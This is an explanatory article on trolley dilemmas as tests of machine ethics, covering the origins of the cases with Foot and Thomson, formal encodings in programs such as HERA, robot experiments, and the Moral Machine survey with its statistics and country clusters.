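# Trolley dilemmas as tests of machine ethics, and the case against them

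## What is a trolley dilemma, and how did it become a test for machines?

A trolley dilemma is an imagined emergency in which some people can survive only if others die. In the best-known version, a runaway tram is heading for five workers, and someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1960s, and psychologists have presented them to tens of thousands of people. Since the 2000s, researchers have also used them to test programs that reason about right and wrong, self-driving cars and, more recently, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

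A *sacrificial dilemma* is any choice in which saving some people requires that others die. A *trolley case* is a sacrificial dilemma with two options whose outcomes the chooser knows for certain. Lillehammer distinguishes several meanings of "the trolley problem" in *The Trolley Problem*, a 2023 collection of essays. The standard meaning among philosophers is the puzzle of explaining why most people judge two cases differently when the harms in them match.

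### The driver, the surgeon, the bystander and the footbridge

The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the tram case in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), where she compared two choices between one life and five. In the first, a judge can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the second, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, onto another, where one man is working. The tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Foot assumed that we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, but that most of us would be appalled at the idea of framing the innocent man.

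Foot also compared two medical cases. Doctors may give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a fifth of it rather than to one patient who needs it all, so she asked why they may not kill someone for "spare parts". The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the trolley problem in 1976, later developed that remark into a full story. In the version called Transplant, from *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985), a surgeon has five dying patients: two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he refuses. Everyone Thomson asked said that the driver may turn the trolley but that the surgeon may not operate.

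Thomson then altered the driver's case. In Bystander at the Switch, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto the side track. In 1985 Thomson thought the passer-by was permitted to do this, though she granted that some people feel more discomfort about it than about the driver's case. In the case most writers now call Footbridge, there is no side track, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Everyone Thomson asked said this would be wrong.

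"Everyone I asked" is weak evidence, and larger surveys support only part of the claim. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people who had visited a side page of the Moral Machine, the MIT website that asks whom a self-driving car should spare. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to sacrifice one person in the switch case and 51% in Footbridge. In all 42 countries, more people accepted switching than pushing. The respondents were self-selected, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the percentages do not describe any nation's population. Still, Awad and colleagues point to other data in which acceptance of pushing has risen over the decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. The evidence that people accept switching more readily than pushing is therefore much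 stronger than the evidence that most people refuse to push, as textbooks often say.

Philosophers are more opposed to pushing. About 1,740 of them answered each question in a 2020 survey. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* report that 63% favored switching and 13% opposed it, while only 22% favored pushing and 56% opposed it. Nearly a quarter gave some other answer in each case. The wording may partly explain these other answers. Thomson asked whether the driver *may* turn the trolley, but the survey asked what one *ought* to do, and someone who thinks turning is allowed but not required fits neither "switch" nor "don't switch".

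### Changing one thing at a time

Trolley cases can be useful even if nobody expects to encounter a runaway trolley. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, compares them to an experiment that sends spiders into orbit to learn how weak gravity affects their webs, which is useful even though spiders do not live in space. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, compares them to the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*. No real gas consists of particles without size that collide without losing energy, yet the law accurately describes how the pressure, volume and temperature of real gases change together in a broad class of conditions. Philosophers likewise hold most features of a case fixed and vary one. If the moral judgement changes, that feature may matter morally, and they hope it will also matter in messier situations. Keeling calls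 this hope "not unreasonable", which is fair, since the analogy makes it plausible but does not confirm it.

These stories treat death as certain to help control the comparison between them. Foot observed that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die, since he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel. She deliberately set this uncertainty aside. Otherwise, the driver might have looked better than the judge simply because his victim had a chance, and she would have learned nothing from the comparison about the principle she wanted to examine.

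That principle was the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm as a means from harm as a side effect. Under the doctrine, a person may sometimes knowingly cause a death that it would be wrong to aim at. The driver does not need the one man to die, whereas the judge does need a death. If the man on the track survived by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver would not then kill him, but if the hanging failed, the judge would have to find another way to kill. The doctrine therefore yields the verdicts most people give, but Foot thought it gave the wrong reason for them. She described a hospital that can save five patients by making a certain gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, who cannot be moved. Making the gas still seems wrong, even though the death would be only a side effect.

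In its place, she distinguished between two kinds of duty. A negative duty is a duty not to injure people, and a positive duty is a duty to help them. Negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The surgeon and the judge would injure one person to help others. In later discussion this became the distinction between killing and letting die. The driver chooses between killing five and killing one, while the surgeon chooses between killing one and letting five die.

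Thomson devised the bystander case as a counterexample to this explanation. A passer-by can either let five people die or throw a switch and kill one. The surgeon faces the same choice, yet it seemed to Thomson that the bystander may act. Perhaps, then, the surgeon acts wrongly because he *uses* the young man. Thomson proposed that an agent uses the one to save the five only if the agent could not have saved them had the one vanished just beforehand. The surgeon meets this condition, but the bystander does not. In the Loop case, however, the side track curves back to join the main line, so the trolley would reach the five from behind if the one man's heavy body did not stop it. The bystander now needs the man there, just as the surgeon needs the young man. Thomson could not believe that an extra stretch of track made so large a moral difference, so she concluded that "using" was not the explanation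 either.

Loop also helps separate two differences between Footbridge and the switch case. In Footbridge, the heavy man's death is the means of saving the five, and someone has to lay hands on him. Loop keeps the first feature, or something close to it (people disagree about whether the death there is intended), and drops the second. Among the visitors Awad and colleagues studied, 72% endorsed the sacrifice in Loop, well above the share for Footbridge and somewhat below that for the plain switch, so both features seem to matter. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of the psychological research, reports the same pattern from modified versions of the cases, in which people found harm least acceptable when the agent both intended it and inflicted it by personal force.

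In 1985, Thomson argued that the bystander may turn the trolley because doing so redirects an existing threat onto fewer people, without any act that in itself violates the one man's rights. Pushing a man off a bridge, by contrast, violates his rights even if the trolley then misses him. But according to *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, a later critique, she came to think she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution, and Lillehammer records that she eventually denied that the bystander may switch the trolley at all. Thomson set out her new view in a 2008 paper, "Turning the Trolley", and the philosopher Frances Kamm answered it in part of her 2013 Tanner Lectures.

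A strict consequentialist, who judges actions only by their outcomes, has no difference between the cases to explain. Each case is a choice between five deaths and one, and the consequentialist recommends the smaller number, other things being equal. But they then have to accept that the surgeon should operate.

### From driverless trains to crashing cars

*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) opened with Foot's tram dilemma and applied it to driverless trains, which were already running at airports and appearing on the metros of London, Paris and Copenhagen. If such a train could detect five railway workers on one track and a child on the other, the paper asked, would we want it to take that into account? It described the trains of the day as "ethically oblivious".

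Machine ethics is the study and design of machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. Allen and colleagues distinguished it from computer ethics, which is about what people do with their computers. They put aside the question of whether a machine could ever be a genuine moral agent and defined the engineering task as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents. They thought this was necessary because many teams build the parts of a complex system, and no one person may understand how the whole will respond to new inputs. Designers therefore cannot settle every choice in advance, so the machine itself has to be able to assess whether its options are acceptable. They also hoped that trying to turn a moral theory into a working program would expose gaps that philosophers had overlooked.

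Wallach and Allen (2009) made the case at book length in *Moral machines*, calling the software in autonomous systems "ethically blind" because none of its decisions involved explicit moral reasoning. The trolley dilemma served more to introduce the subject than to test machines. The 2006 article's other examples are a search engine that collects private data, a bank computer that blocks a traveller's credit card, and a household robot that must decide whether to help a stranger before finishing its owner's chores. The test it discusses is a "moral Turing test", in which a judge reads paired descriptions of real actions by a human and a machine and tries to identify the machine. The test's inventors already doubted whether being indistinguishable from a human was a high enough standard.

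Self-driving cars offered a closer parallel to the tram. They may be much safer than ordinary cars, but Nyholm (2018) starts from the point that they cannot be perfectly safe, so someone has to program them for crashes. The transport researcher Noah Goodall examined this problem in several papers around 2014. In one of his examples, which Keeling retells, an oncoming bus swerves into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Lin argued that cars would need "crash-optimization" as well as crash avoidance, meaning a way to choose the least harmful collision when they cannot avoid one.

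Minimizing harm is an awkward goal for a car. Lin, citing Goodall, imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimizes harm will hit that rider, in effect penalizing people for taking care. Lin also adapted Thomson's bystander case to driving. A human driver is about to run over five pedestrians when the car's safety system takes control and swerves, killing one person. The car would have let five people die if the system had not intervened, but now it has killed someone, and the manufacturer may be held responsible.

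On Lin's account, the biggest change in the move from tram to car is when the decision is made. A startled driver who swerves badly has reacted on instinct, and we tend to forgive it, whereas a programmer decides a year or more ahead, with time to think. That is a good reason to examine the principles behind the program, but it does not show that a two-way choice between deaths is the right way to examine them.

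Keeling has given the clearest statement of what such a case involves. Four conditions define a trolley case for a car:

1. The car must choose one of two actions.
2. It knows what the consequences of each action will be.
3. Each action distributes benefits and burdens over at least two affected parties.
4. No action can satisfy the interests of all of them.

In Keeling's example, a car can either stay on course and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger. His conditions don't require a road, so Transplant also meets them if a surgeon takes the car's place. But the second condition excludes Lin's sacrificial dilemma about risk, so it is not a trolley case by Keeling's definition. In Lin's dilemma, a car on a cliff road meets a bus full of children. He works out whether the car should drive off the edge by multiplying the number of people involved, thirty, by each person's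 chance of dying. If that chance is one in three, a collision would mean ten expected deaths, compared with one if the car drives off the cliff.

### Testing a theory, surveying people, testing a machine

People can use the same story about a tram or a car for quite different purposes, and much of the disagreement over trolley cases comes from confusing those purposes.

Foot and Thomson used their cases to test moral theories. If a theory implies a verdict that looks plainly wrong, that counts against the theory. Keeling uses a case about a self-driving car in the same way, in reply to three critics of trolley cases who had named harm avoidance as the "main safety goal" of human and machine drivers. In his case, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. The car could brake and let him hit the pedestrians, or accelerate into him, killing him but sparing them. If only harm counted, the car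 would have to ram him, but Keeling thinks that braking is surely permissible. His target is a little stronger than what the critics wrote, since a "main safety goal" need not be the only thing that matters morally. This kind of argument requires the verdict on the case to be correct, whether or not it is popular. It requires no actual machine, and Keeling says outright that trolley cases are not a programming tool.

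A survey, by contrast, has no wrong answers. When Awad and colleagues report that 51% would push, they have measured what a certain group of people say should happen in a story. Psychologists can learn from that how people think, but it doesn't show whether pushing is right. The even split is still a problem for any philosophical argument that assumes everybody agrees.

To test a machine with a trolley dilemma, someone presents the dilemma to a program, a car's software or a chatbot and grades the response against a standard. A moral theory could supply that standard, but moral theories conflict on precisely these cases. Survey majorities could also supply it, but the grade would then depend on who took the survey. A machine that pushes the man off the footbridge agrees with about half of the Moral Machine's visitors and about a fifth of philosophers. Foot did not provide a set of correct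 answers either. "In many cases", she wrote, "we find it very hard to know what to say". *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) accepts that dilemmas have appropriate uses in machine ethics but warns that the consequences of misusing them could be catastrophic.

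## How have moral reasoning programs and robots been tested on such cases?

People who build moral reasoning programs usually test them on dilemmas, most often trolley cases. According to Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, builders usually count an implementation as a success if it resolves the dilemma in a particular way. Before chatbots, these programs could not read a story about a tram, so somebody first had to turn the story into symbols, and made a good deal of the moral judgement in doing so.

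### Turning the story into symbols

HERA (short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents") is a software library by Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and colleagues that judges the same situation under several moral principles. Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018), in *Cake, death, and trolleys*, list the six things a person has to supply:

- the actions open to the agent
- background facts that the agent cannot change
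- the possible consequences
- mechanisms, which state the conditions under which each consequence occurs
- utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each item is
- intentions, meaning what the agent aims at in taking each action

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, encode the bystander case with two actions, throwing the switch and refraining. It needs no background facts. There are two possible consequences, the death of the one and the death of the five, and two mechanisms:

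- one dies := throw
- five die := not throw

The sign ":=" means that the left side is true exactly when the right side is. The one person's death has a utility of −1 and his survival +1, while the deaths of the five together have a utility of −5 and their survival +5. A bystander who throws the switch intends the five to survive.

That paper has no footbridge case, but Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, encode one in a related format designed for plans with several steps. In HERA's notation, their model comes to this:

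- one dies := push
- five die := not (one dies)

The utilities for deaths and survivals are the same as before, but the second mechanism has changed. The fate of the five on the footbridge depends on whether the heavy man dies, whereas at the switch it depends directly on what the bystander does.

### Counting deaths, then applying double effect

HERA's utilitarian rule permits an option only if no alternative has a higher total utility, which with these numbers amounts to counting deaths. Throwing the switch scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores 1 − 5 = −4, so the bystander must throw it. Pushing the man also scores 4 and leaving him alone scores −4, so the rule requires the push as well.

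The doctrine of double effect, which the program treats as a list of five conditions, separates the two cases.

| Condition | Throwing the switch | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| The act is not bad in itself | Met (utility 0) | Not met (utility −1) |
| The agent intends nothing bad | Met | Met |
| The agent intends something good | Met (the five survive) | Met (the five survive) |
| Nothing bad is a means to something good | Met | Not met |
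| The good outweighs the bad | Met (total 4) | Met (total 4) |
| Verdict | Permitted | Forbidden |

The program checks for harmful means by testing whether the five would still have lived if the action had gone ahead but the one person had survived. At the switch they would have, because the trolley has already left their track. On the footbridge they would not have, because the second mechanism makes them die whenever the man survives. His death is therefore a means, so the program forbids pushing him.

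These verdicts match the ones most philosophers give, but they depend heavily on choices that the story leaves open. The modellers gave pushing a utility of −1 and throwing the switch a utility of 0, so they supplied one of the two objections to pushing themselves. Lindner and Möllney acknowledge this dependence in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*. In their trolley example, a rule based only on the act itself permits pulling the lever, whereas many textbooks report that such a rule forbids it. They note that they could reproduce the textbook answer by giving the lever pull a negative utility.

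The objection about harmful means can also fail if the events are divided more finely. The footbridge model treats "dead on the track" as a single fact. A modeller could instead split it in two, so that pushing puts the man's body on the track, the body stops the trolley, and the collision kills him. The five would then have lived even if he had survived the collision, so his death is a side effect and the push passes the test for harmful means. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists it among the standard criticisms of the doctrine. A program does not solve it, because the person who writes the model has to decide how finely to divide the events.

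The verdict can even depend on the utility assigned to survival. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, mention that one could reasonably give survival a utility of 0 instead of a positive number, since the people on the track are already alive. The utilitarian verdict would stay the same, because one death (−1) is still better than five (−5). But HERA's version of double effect would now forbid throwing the switch, because the bystander would no longer intend anything with positive utility.

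HERA's definition of causation can also produce surprising results. In another of the 2017 examples, a boat will sink unless the crew throw the biggest passenger overboard. The program permits this under the doctrine of double effect because, in HERA, an action causes a death only if the person would otherwise have lived, and this passenger would have drowned anyway. But it forbids a care robot from lying to an elderly man to get him to exercise, because his false belief is bad and is used as a means to his health. Lindner and colleagues say in one place that the doctrine permits doing nothing at the switch, and in another that the doctrine does not apply.

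HERA's designers want a robot to use several moral principles, so that it can signal uncertainty or ask a human when the principles conflict. They do not claim to have found the right one. Bentzen (2016), in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, suggests matching principles to settings. Most civilian robots would follow a strict rule against making anyone worse off, and robots in disasters or war might follow the principle of double effect. He concedes that the boundaries between settings are hard to draw precisely.

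### Other programs: looking ahead, checking, and learning from ethicists

Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya also built double effect into programs, and in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* they applied it to the classic trolley problem. A prospective logic program works out the consequences of each available decision, then uses stated preferences to choose among them. They picked the trolley problem because it contains a family of dilemmas, which makes it hard to model. A family is a better test than a single case because the program has to change its answer when the causal structure changes, but not when only incidental details do.

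In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord describe a layer that can be added to other people's software to check whether it complies with the doctrine, much as a verifier checks a program for faults. Their formal language is richer than HERA's and can express what an agent believes and intends. Lindner and colleagues object that its treatment of means and ends does not account for harm that several actions cause only in combination. Trolley cases would not reveal this gap, because the agent in them performs just one action.

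GenEth, by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, learns a moral rule from examples, whereas a person writes the rule in all the systems above. Bjørgen and colleagues explain that each example is a pair of actions, described by the features that ethicists consider relevant and labelled to show which action is ethically preferable. The features draw on W. D. Ross's idea of *prima facie* duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. GenEth then uses a technique called inductive logic programming to search for a logical rule that fits the labels, and applies that rule to new pairs.

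The Andersons had taken a similar approach in an earlier medical program. If a patient refused an antibiotic that could save their life, the program could advise a nurse to try again to change the patient's mind. Nallur notes that nobody tested the program with real users. With learning, the programmer doesn't have to rank the duties in advance, but ethicists must still use their judgement to choose the features and supply the labels. If they leave out a feature that matters, the program cannot discover it from their examples.

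### A robot, two stand-ins and a hole

Unlike HERA, a robot is not given a list of consequences and has to predict them. Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu studied this problem in *Towards an ethical robot* (2014). They gave a small wheeled robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings, so that it could predict the results of its possible next moves before choosing one. Other small robots stood in for people and moved towards a hole. The first robot was meant to reach its own destination but to intervene if it predicted that one of them would fall in.

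When one stand-in was at risk, the robot blocked its path and kept it out of the hole. When the researchers sent two towards the hole at once, the robot saved neither in 14 of 33 runs, one in most of the others, and both in a few.

In the 14 failures, the robot kept re-evaluating its choice and changing direction until it ran out of time. The cause was not a bad moral principle, since no sensible principle recommends letting both fall when the robot could save one. A program like HERA could never fail in this way, because its options don't change while it compares them. The test also wasn't strictly a trolley case, because the outcomes were uncertain and saving both was sometimes possible.

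Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst later gave a humanoid robot a similar prediction system and a version of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying orders second and self-protection third. They gave each violation a negative score, with harm to humans the most negative. Nallur calls the result extremely fragile, because a single typing error in those scores could reverse the robot's priorities without stopping the program.

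### What a correct verdict shows

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, distinguish testing whether a program applies its rule correctly from testing whether it has the right rule. They describe an earlier project in which researchers checked a robot's version of Asimov's laws against every possible ranking of two or three candidate tasks. If the robot chose a task that broke the law of self-protection, every alternative would have broken a higher law. This is stronger evidence that the robot applied its rule correctly than a correct answer to one dilemma would be, because it covers all the combinations. But the researchers had not checked whether the rankings reflected what the people affected by the robot valued.

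Dennis and Fisher also describe a smart home that would not evacuate people if a fire broke out in the dark. It was supposed to turn on the lights and get everyone out. They were working with Juno, a re-implementation of HERA, and had chosen double effect as the home's moral principle. The model gave people's safety a utility of 10 and the lights being on a utility of −1, to represent the electricity used. People needed light to see and had to see to leave, so having the lights on was a slightly bad means to the good end of safety. Double effect forbids using a bad means to a good end, however large the benefit.

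The program had applied its rule correctly. Each line of the model looked like common sense, and Dennis and Fisher think many people asked to approve it would have missed the problem. Juno's developers could not agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means to anything. This would solve the problem in the house, but the same kind of change would excuse pushing the man off the footbridge, by separating the harm from the useful event that causes it. A good verdict in one case therefore gives little assurance about the next, even with the same rule and software.

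Users also find some parts of a model hard to write. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) adapts HERA so that HERA's values can change between day and night. It reports that users struggled to state the goal of each action, so the software works out the goals from a general list of aims for the whole system.

Passing a trolley case still helps a programmer check the code. If HERA permitted the push under double effect with the model as written, something would be wrong with the code. But passing doesn't show whether the machine could have noticed the people on the track, worked out that the man's body would stop the trolley, or recognized that any of this mattered, because a person did all of that beforehand. In *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan observe that research in machine ethics has concentrated on how well a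 system implements a given theory and has neglected basic moral competence.

### Looking for a way out

A program given two options doesn't need to look for another, and Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues (2018) argue in *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* that this can teach designers the wrong lesson. They define a moral quasi-dilemma as a situation in which every course of action the agent knows of breaks some moral requirement, but the agent doesn't know whether a better one exists. In their example, the agent is in the position of Foot's driver, ten seconds from the junction, in a cab with many buttons and levers besides the switch, one of which might work an emergency brake.

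If a way out exists, an agent that treats the situation as a true dilemma is certain to do avoidable harm. Sometimes it could find the way out by thinking through more plans. At other times it would have to try something, which could make matters worse, though shouting and waving at the workers is unlikely to do harm. According to Kasenberg and colleagues, most architectures for moral machines either assume that the dilemma is real or work in simulated worlds small enough to search completely.

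Much of the difficulty comes from searching through alternative plans. To approve a plan under the utilitarian rule, the program must establish that no other plan could lead to a better outcome. Lindner and colleagues prove that this check is PSPACE-complete in general, which means that no known method can do it efficiently as problems grow. A trolley case has only one alternative, so even the most demanding rule they study only requires comparing 4 with −4.

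Kasenberg and colleagues still defend trolley cases. Like Lin and Keeling, they respond to the criticism that the cases are unrealistic by saying that the cases are contrived on purpose, to bring out key features of moral judgement. Limiting the choice to two options also helps in debugging HERA, because a third would make it harder to see which condition produced the answer. These reasons justify using trolley cases to study moral judgement and debug programs, but not to predict what a robot will do in a real emergency, where it must also work out what its options are.

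Kasenberg and colleagues say that an agent under time pressure needs a way to stop searching while it can still carry out the least bad action it has found. Winfield's robot had no way to do this. If the search ends without finding an option that avoids harm, the agent needs a rule for choosing between the remaining harms, and a two-option case can test whether it applies that rule correctly.

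## What did the Moral Machine ask, and what did people answer?

A self-driving car that cannot avoid every harm needs a rule for choosing between harms. Moral theories support different rules, so a group of researchers studied what the public would accept. They began in 2015 with small surveys of Americans, then built the Moral Machine, which collected almost 40 million answers from around the world.

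### Cars that people praise but would not buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reported six online surveys of 1,928 US residents. In the basic case, a self-driving car is about to hit ten pedestrians and can save them only by swerving and killing its one passenger. In the first survey, 76% of participants said that sacrificing the passenger would be more moral. They also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (keep deaths as low as possible). The median rating was 85. When they predicted how manufacturers would program the cars, their median prediction was 70.

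Only 23% of participants approved of killing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved until it matched the level in the first survey. With one passenger and one pedestrian, counting deaths gives no reason to prefer either, so most participants seem to have favored the passenger when the numbers were equal.

The third survey asked people to imagine themselves in the car, in some versions with a family member beside them. On average, they still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not. But their median likelihood of buying such a car was only 19 on a scale from 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if that meant killing ten or twenty pedestrians. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received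 a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but 33 as a car to buy for themselves.

Participants wanted other people's cars to minimize deaths and their own car to protect them. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated but each person is tempted to free-ride. Governments often solve such problems by law, for example by requiring children to be vaccinated before starting school. The last two surveys suggest that a law requiring self-driving cars to minimize deaths might backfire. Participants mostly opposed one, and their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. If self-driving cars prevent most accidents, a law that deterred buyers could lead to more deaths than it prevented in the rare crashes it governed.

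The gap between approving and buying appeared both when people gave ratings and when they divided points, so it probably does not depend on one way of asking. The argument about regulation is weaker because it depends on the answers predicting real purchases. Participants judged cars they could not yet buy, just after reading a story in which the car killed them and sometimes their child. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap reflects opinion at the start of a public debate and may not last.

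### The case for asking everybody

These surveys mostly varied the number of people at risk and who was in the car. Testing whether age, sex or jaywalking also matters soon produces millions of possible combinations, and comparing countries requires many respondents in each country. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan therefore joined Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and others in building a website that people would visit for fun and share with their friends.

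Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, gave two main reasons for asking the public. First, a car needs a rule for emergencies before one happens, however rare they are. Second, the rule has to be acceptable to the people who buy the cars and to those who share the road with them. Even if ethicists agreed on a rule, their work would be useless if citizens rejected it and kept driving ordinary cars.

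This argument is about public acceptance, so it would hold even if people's moral views were mistaken. Awad and colleagues say that public preferences need not be "the primary arbiter" of policy, but that policymakers should know them. The argument's strength depends on whether people would really refuse a safer car because of how it behaves in a very rare crash. The main evidence that they would is the purchase ratings from the earlier surveys.

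### Thirteen crashes

The Moral Machine opened on 23 June 2016, and the published results cover answers given until 20 December 2017. A visitor sees two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes have suddenly failed. In one picture the car stays on course and kills one group, and in the other it swerves and kills a different group. The question is "What should the self-driving car do?", and the visitor answers by choosing a picture. There is no way to answer that the car should treat both groups equally, and this omission later became the subject of a dispute.

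Each group has one to five members, drawn from twenty characters. Besides ordinary men and women, the characters include elderly people, children, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, athletes, large people, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Visitors see only icons unless they click a button for a written description.

A session consists of thirteen dilemmas. One is completely random. The other twelve come in pairs, with each pair testing one of six factors.

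| Factor | How the two groups differ | Distinct pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Pets against the same number of people | 193,038 |
| Social value | For example, a homeless person against an executive | 58,547 |
| Gender | Female characters against their male counterparts | 791 |
| Age | Younger characters against older ones of the same gender | 461 |
| Fitness | Fitter characters against less fit ones of the same gender | 461 |
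| Number | A group against a copy of itself with extra members | 1,168,629 |

Awad and colleagues calculated the count in the gender row, for example, from seven matched pairs of characters, such as girl and boy. There are 791 ways to pick one to five of these pairs if repeats are allowed. The six rows add up to 1,421,927 pairings.

Three more factors vary within each of these pairings. Either group can be the one that dies if the car stays on course, which doubles the total. Both groups can be pedestrians, or either one can be inside the car and die if the car hits a concrete barrier, which triples it. The crossing can have no signals, or a given group of pedestrians can be crossing legally or illegally, which triples it again. Multiplying the 1,421,927 pairings by 18 gives 25,594,686 scenarios, which most accounts of the project round to 26 million.

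The matching makes the comparisons fair. In an age dilemma, the two groups have the same size and mix of genders, so a visitor who consistently spares the young isn't responding to size or gender. The matching also limits what we can conclude from the answers. In the number dilemmas, the larger group always contains a copy of the smaller one, so a visitor may have to choose between one doctor and a group of one doctor and two children, but never between one doctor and three people who aren't doctors.

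### What a score of 0.49 means

No visitor sees more than a tiny fraction of the scenarios, so the researchers needed a statistic that combines answers to different ones. They used the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), which measures how much one attribute changes the chance of being spared, averaged over all the other attributes. For age, it is

AMCE = Σ *p*(*c*) × [*P*(spared | young, *c*) − *P*(spared | old, *c*)]

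Here *c* is one combination of the other attributes, such as pedestrians crossing legally in the car's path. *P*(spared | young, *c*) is the probability that visitors spare a young group in those circumstances, and *P*(spared | old, *c*) is the same probability for an old group. The difference is the effect of age in those circumstances. The weight *p*(*c*) is the share of cases with that combination, and Σ adds up the weighted differences over all combinations.

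The AMCE for age was 0.49, which means that the younger group's probability of being spared was 0.49 higher than the older group's. Exactly one group survives in each age dilemma, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and the younger group's is (1 + 0.49) ÷ 2, or about 0.745. Visitors therefore spared the young about three times in four. The score does not mean that 49% of visitors preferred the young, or that young characters were 49% more likely to survive. By the same arithmetic, the AMCE of 0.06 for staying on course means that visitors chose it about 53% of the time. A score of 0 would mean that visitors chose each option half the time, and a score of 1 would mean that they made the same choice every time.

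An average like this can hide disagreement. The score for age would be nearly the same whether every visitor spared the young in three dilemmas out of four, or half of them always spared the young and the other half chose at random. A car company would learn very different things about its customers in the two cases.

The scores also depend on which comparisons the designers included. The main analysis never sets a young group against another young group, for example. Awad and colleagues expected that giving such same-type dilemmas equal weight would halve the scores for age, gender, fitness, status and species, because an attribute cannot influence a choice between two groups that share it. They expected the score for number to stay the same and the scores for staying on course, for pedestrians and for obeying the law to rise. The scores therefore rank the factors only for this set of questions,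 and they do not measure how much people generally care about age compared with the number of lives.

Other features of the design mattered less. The scores barely changed with a dilemma's place in the session, which picture was on the left, or whether the visitor used a phone or a computer. Visitors who opened the written descriptions had somewhat stronger preferences than those who relied on the icons, so misread pictures probably weakened the results slightly rather than creating them.

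### People, numbers and youth

The data contain 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues suggest that these preferences could be "building blocks" for discussions of machine ethics. However, the preference for the young conflicts with official German guidelines that rule out distinctions by age.

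Visitors' next strongest preference, a moderate one, was for pedestrians who cross legally. Weaker preferences followed for people of higher status, the fit and women, in that order. Visitors favored pedestrians over passengers only weakly, and their preference for staying on course was the weakest of all. In the accepted manuscript, Awad and colleagues say these last two preferences seem too weak to matter much for policy.

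The score for status mainly reflects how visitors treated executives and homeless people, because the researchers left out dilemmas with doctors, pregnant women or criminals to get a cleaner measure. It is weak evidence of whether visitors would distinguish between, say, an executive and a nurse.

A separate analysis of the random dilemmas compared each character, standing alone, with an ordinary adult. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman were the most likely to be spared. A girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher than an adult's, and a cat's was 0.16 lower. The criminal ranked below the dog, which is an uncomfortable result for anyone who wants cars to follow public preferences. It also suggests that some visitors treated the exercise as a game, since the icon did not show what the crime was.

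Nearly 493,000 visitors also answered questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. Men and women both favored female characters, for example, though women did so more strongly. Preferences differed more noticeably between countries.

### Three groups of countries

To compare countries, the researchers took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and calculated all nine scores for each. They rescaled the scores so that each factor counted equally, then used a program that starts with every country on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. Three large clusters emerged:

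- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** many countries in East Asia and the Islamic world, including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, along with France and a number of places with French ties.

The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had stronger preferences for women and fit people, and a much weaker preference for people over pets. All three clusters favored pedestrians and law-abiding characters to about the same degree. Because the method compares countries with one another, a low score for the Eastern cluster means a weaker preference for the young rather than a preference for the old.

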